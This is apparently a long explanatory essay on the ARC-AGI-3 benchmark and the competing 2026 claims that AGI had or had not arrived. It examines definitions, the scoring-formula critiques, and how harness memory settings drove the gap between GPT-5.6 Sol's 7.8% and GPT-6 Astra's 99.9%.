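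At the launch, Chollet said his team was working on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5 and would release a new benchmark every year, according to Sherwood News' *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher*. According to Summify's summary, he predicted AGI by about 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. He seems to have expected AI to beat ARC-AGI-3, and probably several later versions, before AGI arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that beating ARC-AGI-3 would signal its arrival.

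After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would be here once it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The foundation's definition justifies a new test after every success, because an AGI must be able to learn *any* human skill and no finite number of passed tests can show that. A critic may still see this as changing the standard. The 2024 criterion also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how inventive the test designers are. A team that ran out of ideas would declare AGI sooner than a more imaginative team would.

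Some invented numbers show how much more a failure can reveal than a success. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is an AGI. They believe that an AGI would have a 95% chance of a high score, with the other 5% allowing for technical faults and unsuitable test conditions. They also believe that a model that is not an AGI would have a 30% chance of a high score. Out of 1,000 such models:

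| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not AGI | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

Of the 365 models with high scores, 95 are AGIs, so a high score raises the probability that a model is an AGI from 10% to 26%. A model with a high score is therefore still probably not an AGI. Only 5 of the 635 models with low scores are AGIs, so a low score reduces the probability from 10% to 0.8%.

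These results depend on the assumptions, and people disagreed about exactly those. Donkers told Push to Talk, as a personal opinion, that only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would saturate the test. Someone who agreed might give a model that is not an AGI only a 5% chance of a high score. Someone who thought that the foundation's rules were holding models back might give even an AGI only a 60% chance. Starting from 10% each time, the probability of AGI changes as follows:

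| Chance of a high score if AGI | Chance of a high score if not AGI | Probability of AGI after a high score | Probability of AGI after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |

Donkers's view makes a high score far more impressive but hardly changes what a low one means. Doubts about the rules mainly weaken the gap argument because, given those doubts, a low score reduces the probability only from 10% to 6%.

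The way the foundation counts effort also makes a high score less impressive than the 2019 definition would suggest. The action count starts with the first move of a game, so it leaves out a tester's decades of ordinary life, a model's training on a large part of everything people have written, and the computing the model does between moves. A model can therefore match people on actions while using vastly more experience and computing, and may still learn far less efficiently than a person does. If a model fails despite these advantages, and the conditions were fair, it has a real weakness.

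## The view that AGI had already arrived

Several prominent people concluded from the AI models of 2026 that AGI already existed. They generally did not deny that models had failed Chollet's games, but they defined AGI differently or did not define it at all. Under most of their definitions, a model could score low on the games and still count as AGI.

### Huang's billion-dollar company and Gubrud's 1997 definition

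In the week that ARC-AGI-3 came out, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and whether that was five to 20 years away. Huang then added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," so a company that reached that value and then collapsed would count. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

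Fridman proposed the definition and Huang accepted it, though Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits it to Huang. Huang's claim was therefore much smaller than the headlines suggested. He predicted that an AI could take one business to a high valuation, perhaps briefly. In September the analyst Gil Luria still called this "a hypothetical", because nobody had yet seen an AI agent, or one person with an AI model, build such a company.

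Semafor's April item credited an unnamed physicist with inventing the term AGI. The description fits Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase in a 1997 conference paper while a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Semafor did not give the physicist's reasons for thinking that AGI had arrived, so the best available guide to them is the 1997 definition. Under that definition, a system must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

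A frontier model of early 2026 arguably met the first two parts, since it worked far faster than a person and had more general knowledge than anyone alive. The third part is harder to meet because many operations still needed people, though the word "essentially" allows some exceptions. None of the three parts concerns how much practice a system needs, so failing an unfamiliar game would count against the model only as one more operation it could not handle.

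Gubrud's paper soon sank into obscurity, according to Kahn. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in the early 2000s for a book Ben Goertzel was co-editing. The book's definition included systems' ability to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built, so the usage that caught on was closer to Chollet's from the beginning than Gubrud's was. In any case, inventing a term gives no one much authority over its later meaning, and Gubrud and Legg had different things in mind.

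In *Nature* that February, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to data science, had argued that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. Duraisamy (2026) endorsed the article in a blog post, *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, and added that nobody requires a Nobel-winning discovery before calling a physicist intelligent. This is a fair complaint about definitions that no individual person could meet, including the foundation's "any skill" definition.

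Valerio Capraro, Gary Marcus and Walter Quattrociocchi replied to claims of this kind in a piece excerpted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026). They objected that much of the case rested on benchmarks, and that doing well on a benchmark is different from handling something new. Capraro added that different processes can produce the same output. A month later, the ARC-AGI-3 launch scores supported their argument.

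### Brockman and the "AGI era"

People at OpenAI had been moving towards declaring AGI for months. In April, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reported the company's estimate of how close it was. In August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, suggested in *Did We Already Reach AGI?* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that society might have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it. Both statements came before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so neither relied on its score on the games.

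Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the company released Astra on 3 September. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as telling the newsletter Stratechery more bluntly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

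His main reason was Astra's ability to use a computer. He said in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that it could "zip through spreadsheets, fill out forms, and navigate across web pages". He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment but now thought it had arrived piece by piece. If so, there may be no single model that was the first AGI, just as there is no single day when a child becomes an adult, except legally.

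OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, compared with 65.7% for the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took 75. This is a useful product improvement but not a dramatic one, and it is hard to see why a score of 72.6% would amount to AGI if 65.7% did not.

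Brockman also posted on X that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". The foundation had declined to call the result AGI, but OpenAI's publicity now included a test that others had used as evidence against AGI. Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia chips. He did not mention the billion-dollar company again. AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Both Huang and Brockman clearly did, though that does not mean they were wrong.

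### Definitions that a game score does not settle

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Brockman did not explicitly rely on this definition, but it is the company's best known. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no Astra score for GDPval, an evaluation of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. A GDPval score would have been more relevant than the games, though not conclusive, because a job is more than a set of separate tasks.

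OpenAI's other results show how loosely the games are connected to most of what people mean by useful AI. They include figures for two models released before Astra:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
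| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of benchmarks) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

Astra scored 99.9% with the setup that kept its hidden reasoning between moves. With the Standard harness it scored 62.7%, which was still eight times Sol's score, while the composite index rose by only 0.3 points from Sol to Astra. Scores on the professional tasks also improved a lot, so the abilities are somewhat related. But Astra, which plays unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, still failed more than half of AutomationBench.

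Economic definitions also depend on factors other than a system's abilities. According to Kahn, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A chatbot with enough advertising might meet that definition without being able to learn a new game, while a far more capable system would never meet it if its owner gave it away.

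Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look at interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra's release barely affected them. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect growth of 10% a year. It is weak evidence about whether AGI existed, because investors can be wrong and a new technology can take decades to change an economy.

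Other definitions compare a machine with a person across many abilities. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues define an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains and combine the results into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems is one of these domains, so a system could fail it entirely and still score 90%.

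Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a stricter rule in March 2026. Their framework also has ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, but an AGI would have to reach at least the human median in every one. A serious weakness in learning would rule out AGI, as in Chollet's argument, and so would a weakness in social cognition, which the games do not test. However, the framework's bar for learning would be lower than the foundation's. The median player of the public game ls20 could have scored at most 54%, so a model could match an ordinary adult on that game and still score far below 100%.

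An earlier DeepMind scheme divides AGI into levels. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scheme's 2025 update put existing models at "emerging" AGI, below "competent" AGI. Someone who says AGI is here and someone who says it is years away may therefore agree completely about the models but have different levels in mind.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task, mastering a new video game within hours, is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests, but a system could fail it and still pass. Another is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any adult could write that screenplay, so the standard has shifted from ordinary human ability to that of the best people.

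### The argument from mathematics

The best argument against Chollet's test comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the summer of 2026. The model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, where removing any single line never splits a connected part of the network in two. According to the conjecture, every such network has a collection of closed loops in which each line belongs to exactly two loops. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are the loops, and each edge borders two faces. The same method works for any such network that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Other networks have no ready-made faces, and no one had proved the general case.

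In Chollet's argument, a machine that lacks even one learnable skill is not an AGI, however brilliant it is elsewhere. That proving a theorem is harder than playing a small game is therefore not enough to conclude that Sol was an AGI. The model family also had more mundane gaps. When Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours".

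But the proof does count against Chollet's explanation of the low scores. He had said that models know a great deal but have "very low ability to recombine" that knowledge on a new problem. Nobody had written down a proof of the conjecture, so Sol could not have remembered one. It must have combined known ideas in a new way or found new ones, and either is hard to reconcile with a very low ability to recombine knowledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a similar standard in mind before Astra's release. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing".

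Chollet's side can reply that mathematics gives reasoning models enough knowledge and exact feedback, and the foundation holds that they can automate any domain where they have both. A model can train on most of the published literature, practise on problems with known answers, and then try arguments until a proof passes every check. Under the 2019 formula, an original proof shows high skill and high generalisation difficulty, but the amount of experience behind it is unknown and probably enormous, so the model could still count as an inefficient learner.

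The reply needs some care, because ARC-AGI-3 also lets a model think for any length of time between moves, just as a model working on a proof may discard a thousand failed attempts. The more important difference is in the information the model is given. A conjecture comes with its definitions, permitted steps and goal, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover the equivalents, and each experiment uses up a move. Mathematics severely tests planning and perhaps modelling, but it leaves exploration and goal-setting largely untested, so Sol could have been superb at planning and modelling but poor at exploring and setting goals.

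The scores of Sol and Claude Opus 5 fit this. Sol scored ten points higher than Opus 5 on FrontierMath but 22 points lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games. That reversal would be surprising if both tests measured one general ability. However, two models are a small sample, and critics blamed ARC-AGI-3's rules for part of Sol's low score.

If the reply is right, the year's other AI successes in mathematics should cluster where people have already stated the problem and a computer can check the answer. They mostly did. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann reduced it to 240. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, an internal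 model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it with other results from the same ten days, including proofs that separated major algebraic complexity classes. The physics results on the list were more tentative and included a "candidate" framework for quantising gravity and a "proposed" definition of the Standard Model. Experiment and argument settle such proposals slowly, so one would expect this contrast if the progress in mathematics had depended on exact checking. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so people did much of what counts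 as goal-setting in the games.

After these results, the reply still holds as a point about efficiency, but it is much weaker as a description of what models can do. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted generations of experts who knew the standard methods thoroughly, so practised technique alone is a weak explanation for its proof. Broader reading and persistent search may have been decisive, but combining ideas from scattered fields is a form of recombining knowledge. By the end of 2026, Chollet's claim about recombination was no longer tenable for mathematics, whatever its merits for unfamiliar games in March.

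The later proofs are weaker evidence against the test than Sol's. From September onwards, OpenAI had a model that did very well at both mathematics and the games, so its later proofs no longer showed that a model could be good at mathematics without being good at the games.

### "An irrelevant marketing term"

Two days before Brockman's briefing, Altman appeared in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, a podcast episode scheduled for 1 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes him most fully. Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI.

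This change of mind was gradual. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and by that August he was saying that the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). People with nothing to sell share this view. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the term now makes different listeners imagine totally different things. She thinks it had stopped being useful by 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly not at human level in most ways.

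Declaring AGI once had contractual consequences. Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI covered the models that OpenAI developed up to AGI but excluded AGI itself, so Microsoft could have lost access to the technology if OpenAI declared AGI. That was no longer true by September 2026. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI could by then declare AGI with almost no consequences, so a declaration carried little information.

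Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but thought it "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve it to keep raising money. Altman's position is also awkward for Chollet, because if the term is meaningless, so is the claim that "we do not have AGI". The foundation could, without losing any substance, say instead that models learn unfamiliar games much less efficiently than people do.

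### Facts and definitions

Huang and Chollet hardly disagreed about any fact in March. Huang did not say that models could learn the games, and Chollet's argument does not rule out an AI that builds a billion-dollar company. They disagreed about whether to call such a system AGI. Whether an AGI has to learn efficiently is also a question of definition, and so is whether to compare it with a median adult, a well-educated one or humanity as a whole. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, raised another such question when she asked Information Age why economic value should "define the threshold for general intelligence in the first place". Experiments cannot settle these questions, though people can have good reasons for preferring one answer.

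Evidence could show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, once someone has defined which work counts, but OpenAI's published results did not settle this. Evidence could also show whether an AI can build a large company alone, and whether Walsh is right to bet that Astra fails at some "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". Assessing the mathematical argument requires knowing how much training and search went into each proof, which the companies know better than anyone else. Chollet's original argument depends on whether Sol scored 7.8% because it could not learn the games or because of the conditions under which it had to play them.

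## The view that the test's rules produced the low scores

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 offered two explanations for the low scores of spring 2026 other than models being bad at learning. One was that the scoring formula turned mediocre play into scores close to zero. The other was that the foundation's software discarded most of a model's thinking after every move, so the model kept having to start again. The formula explains very little of the spring scores. The memory problem was real, and it explains more of the gap for the models of July and September than for those of March.

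### Complaints about the formula

By the day after the launch, the X account @scaling01 had published a long list of objections. According to Harvey (2026) in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, its overall charge was that the foundation had designed the method to produce low scores.

The first item on the list was the original human baseline, the second-best of about ten first-time players. The foundation picked that player separately for each level, so the baseline for a whole game could combine different people's results, and perhaps no single tester matched it across the whole game. Chollet replied in an online discussion that the testers were ordinary members of the public, many of them out of work, and that even the best of them used far more actions than a perfect first attempt would need. Both points are fair, but they don't make the second-best of ten a typical player.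 The switch to the median finisher in April resolved this objection.

Another complaint was that the squared penalty makes it impossible to tell from a score how many levels a model completed. This is true, especially near zero. If every game has six levels, a model that completes the first level of every game, using five times the baseline number of actions, scores 0.19%. So does a model that plays the first level perfectly in one game out of 25 and completes nothing else. GPT-5.4's launch score of 0.20% could have come from either result.

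Chollet defended the penalty by saying that it discounts brute force and that the formula follows a standard measure from robotics. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, identifies the measure as Success weighted by Path Length, which scores a robot on whether it reached its destination and how direct its route was. But that measure uses the ratio of the shortest route to the route taken, without squaring it. The foundation added the squaring and kept it in the April revision.

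Harvey also objected that an AI earned nothing extra for beating people. The foundation partly fixed this in April by raising the maximum level score, though the score for a whole game is still capped at 100%. The same article wrongly claimed that people received bonus points for being more efficient than the AI. The published formula has no such bonus. The article was also wrong that the foundation had left out models that use extended reasoning, since the technical paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 at its "Max" setting, GPT-5.4 at "High" and a reasoning version of Grok.

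### "100%" against "below 1%"

@scaling01's best objection was that the two launch figures, 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI, measured different things. The account tried to work out what people would score under the formula used for the models. It assumed that a typical tester completes 60% of the levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, which gives

0.6 × (1 / 1.5)² = 26.7%

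A weak tester who completes 30% of the levels with three times as many actions would score about 3%. These rough guesses ignore the extra weight of the later levels. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's recordings of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the revised rules.

The foundation replied that its claim had always been about whether people can solve the games. The launch announcement's wording did encourage the wrong comparison, but by September ARC Prize was writing, accurately, that humans "can solve 100% of the environments".

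Replacing 100% with 48% roughly halves the human score but doesn't change the AI score. A model at 0.5% is still very far from 48%, even allowing for the hidden games being harder than the public ones.

### How much the formula could have hidden

The foundation stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so squaring the ratio cannot have reduced a score by more than a factor of five. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score in the technical paper, 0.50%, and would have scored no more than 2.5% without the squaring.

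Ignoring efficiency altogether would raise scores more. A completed level earns at least 4% of full credit, so giving full credit for every completed level could multiply a score by at most 25. Opus 4.6 would reach 12.5% only if it had earned the minimum on every level it completed, so its score would probably be a good deal lower. In a game with six levels, 12.5% is slightly less than the credit for finishing the first two.

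The revision barely changed the first models' scores. Harvey gave launch scores of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.26% for GPT-5.4. After the revision, the scores in the technical paper were 0.50% and 0.20%. A more lenient rule should not have lowered GPT-5.4's score, so something else must also have changed, such as the games or the run that the foundation counted.

These limits apply only to levels that a model completed. The cut-off after five times the baseline could also have kept models from reaching levels they would have played well. For example, a model might need six times the baseline to complete the first level of a six-level game, but then understand the game and match the baseline on the other five. It would score 95% without the cut-off and zero with it. The foundation called the effect of the cut-off "negligible" because a level that takes so many actions earns hardly anything, but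 this reason doesn't account for the points lost on later levels.

That example is extreme, but ARC Prize observed in September that frontier models do behave somewhat like this. Once a model understands the mechanics of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It is unknown whether a spring model would have reached that point with more moves, but the logs give some reason to doubt it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on the fourth level of the public game dc22, going through five contradictory theories and repeatedly clicking on the same spot.

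### What a model loses between moves

A player that goes through five contradictory theories may be bad at understanding games, or it may have forgotten why it rejected the first four. The foundation's original software made forgetting a serious possibility.

Reasoning models produce two kinds of text. They first write private reasoning, which can run to thousands of words, and then a reply. In the maze game ls20, where a symbol changes shape when the player's block passes over a certain object, one move went roughly like this:

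1. The software sent the model the current grid, along with a record of earlier moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned in private. It might have concluded that the object changes the symbol, that two more visits would produce a match, and that it had just enough moves left for the trip.
3. The model replied with an action and any notes it chose to add.
4. The software passed the action to the game and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
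5. On the next move, the model could see that the block had gone left. Unless its notes gave the reason, it had to work out the rule, the number of visits and the route again, and it might reach a different conclusion.

The problem was worst for experiments, because a model that pressed a key to test an idea would see the result but might no longer have the idea.

The software also limited the record of moves, deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 grids. One of the most efficient AI systems on the public games has averaged 265 actions per game. A model using the foundation's software would therefore have lost its record of the early levels, where each game teaches its basic rules, long before it reached the late levels, which account for most of the score.

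Good notes could have protected the models, but the foundation's original instructions asked for "the exact action you want to take" and mentioned only afterwards that the whole reply would be carried forward. ARC Prize reported on 1 June that GPT and Gemini models had taken the request literally and returned only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1", so they passed no notes to their next move. The foundation then rewrote the instructions to invite notes explicitly, but did not retest the six models it had already scored.

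This is a flaw in the spring results for OpenAI's and Google's models, but it probably didn't lower their scores much. Claude models did write out their reasoning in their replies under the original instructions, and Opus 4.6 still scored only 0.50%, compared with 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

In July, OpenAI's own staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an old problem in mathematics and finish *Pokémon FireRed* but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. When they read its game logs, the model "didn't appear too bright", according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They suspected the software and changed two things:

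- **Retained reasoning** kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so each move could build on the thinking behind the last one.
- **Compaction** replaced the deletion of old messages. When the conversation grew too long, the model continued from a summary of it.

OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. Neither contains any information about ARC-AGI-3.

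On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the foundation's software and 38.3% with the two settings on. With them on, it also produced about one-sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. The most striking change was in cd82, where Sol completed all six levels. No frontier model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 had finished it.

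OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. It published only a combined score for the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more. The design was otherwise good. Both runs used the same model and games, so any familiarity Sol had with the public games should have helped it about equally in both. The 25-point difference is therefore good evidence that memory was limiting Sol's score.

The experiment also helps show whether models misunderstood the games or kept forgetting what they had learned, which the game logs had left open. For Sol, much of the problem was forgetting, because a model that couldn't combine what it knew would not have finished cd82 just by remembering its earlier thoughts. But Sol's 38.3% was still below OpenAI's own estimate of 48% for the average person, so better memory did not close the whole gap.

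Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said general settings were acceptable if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and any customer could use them. He added that the foundation had been discussing with OpenAI how best to test its models, especially regarding compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue" but thought this tolerable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and costs.

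The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If it did, part of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol that month, 30.2% to 7.8%, came from the interface.

### Claude Opus 5 inside AVO

Nvidia did much more than change two settings. Its research system AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) is a coding agent, which runs a language model in a loop where the model can write programs, execute them and act on the results. Nvidia originally used it to speed up low-level programs for its own chips. In one seven-day run, AVO tried more than 500 approaches and saved 40 versions of a program.

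To keep going for that long, AVO stores earlier results and reasoning in a permanent memory. A separate supervisor component checks for signs that the main agent is stuck and can steer it towards another strategy. On 21 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that AVO, running Claude Opus 5, had scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, a system designed for the games, had completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions.

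Nvidia wrote in the announcement's subtitle that AVO "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but warned further down that the two numbers do not measure AVO's contribution. The 30% came from the 55 semi-private games and the 100% from the 25 public ones, and the reasoning settings also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had little time before the model's release and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at the "High" setting.

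The public games are easier by design, and models using the same software score higher on them than on the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. Opus 5 would therefore probably have started well above 30% on the public games, so AVO contributed less than 70 points.

Developers can also play the public games as often as they like, see where their system fails and adjust it until it succeeds, even without writing any solutions into it. By August, recordings of the games had been online for months and could have ended up in a model's training data. A perfect public score is therefore weak evidence of how the same system would do on a game that nobody outside the foundation has seen. This doesn't mean that Nvidia did anything improper.

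AVO's result is not a fluke. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score for Opus 5 in another general-purpose agent system, whose code is public. Opus 5 completed every level in both systems and in a third separate system, VISTA.

The result also weakens some critics' complaint that the test was unfair because people saw a picture on a screen while models had to read a grid as text. Opus 5 completed everything when AVO gave it only the text grid, so reading the grid was evidently not the obstacle for that model.

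### Purpose-built systems and unseen games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to develop harnesses, the software around a model, using three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University, which let the model write code to search its own history, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. On the game bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

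The technical paper concluded from this that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones, but the example supports this only weakly. According to the paper, the researchers had access to three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 should have been new to them, yet the harness worked almost perfectly on it. The example does show that the benefit varied enormously between games. It may be relevant that bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, whereas half of the 12 people who tried tr87 finished it.

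Better evidence came from the foundation's own prize competition, which scores entries on hidden games. The winner of the 2025 preview contest had scored 12.58%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with 72.56%. Entries had to run offline, so they could not call frontier models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The model tested its ideas in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remained available after its working context filled up. Lasting notes like these are very close to what the spring models lacked, and a list of rejected ideas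 might have helped Opus 4.8 on dc22.

By the end of the year, purpose-built systems could clearly succeed on unseen games. It is harder to say how much of that success was due to memory. Frieder attributes the performance to many design and training choices working together, with no single decisive component. One version of the model also had extra training for the task.

### The same model in two setups

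The cleanest evidence on memory comes from September, when the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the hidden reasoning and to compact long histories, as in OpenAI's July experiment. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers:

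| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, sets the best Standard result against the best adapter result, though the two runs used different levels of effort. At equal effort, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points and always cost less. The best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best adapter run about $19,000. Standard runs cost more because the model forgot its earlier reasoning and had to repeat it.

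Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

If a model does no hidden reasoning, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain in the bottom row must have come from something else, most likely the better treatment of long histories. This suggests that compaction was at least as important as retained reasoning, which OpenAI's July experiment could not show.

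In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Memory could explain this surprising result. With no hidden reasoning, the model may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that reasoning in the hidden part, which the harness discards. The foundation did not test this explanation.

Later models show the same pattern. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The Standard harness also changed the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led there with 81.2%, possibly because Claude models write more useful notes, as they did in the spring.

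### Why 7.8% and 99.9% are not comparable

Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9% score with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done so. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the two runs differed in memory as well as model. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for Sol and 99.95% for Astra in one column without naming the harnesses.

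Sol's score with better memory on the semi-private games is known only roughly. OpenAI's launch material for Astra estimated it at about 30%, in a note quoted by intenex, an online commenter who thought the main chart misleading for showing 7.8% instead. With that estimate, it is possible to separate the two changes:

| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% |
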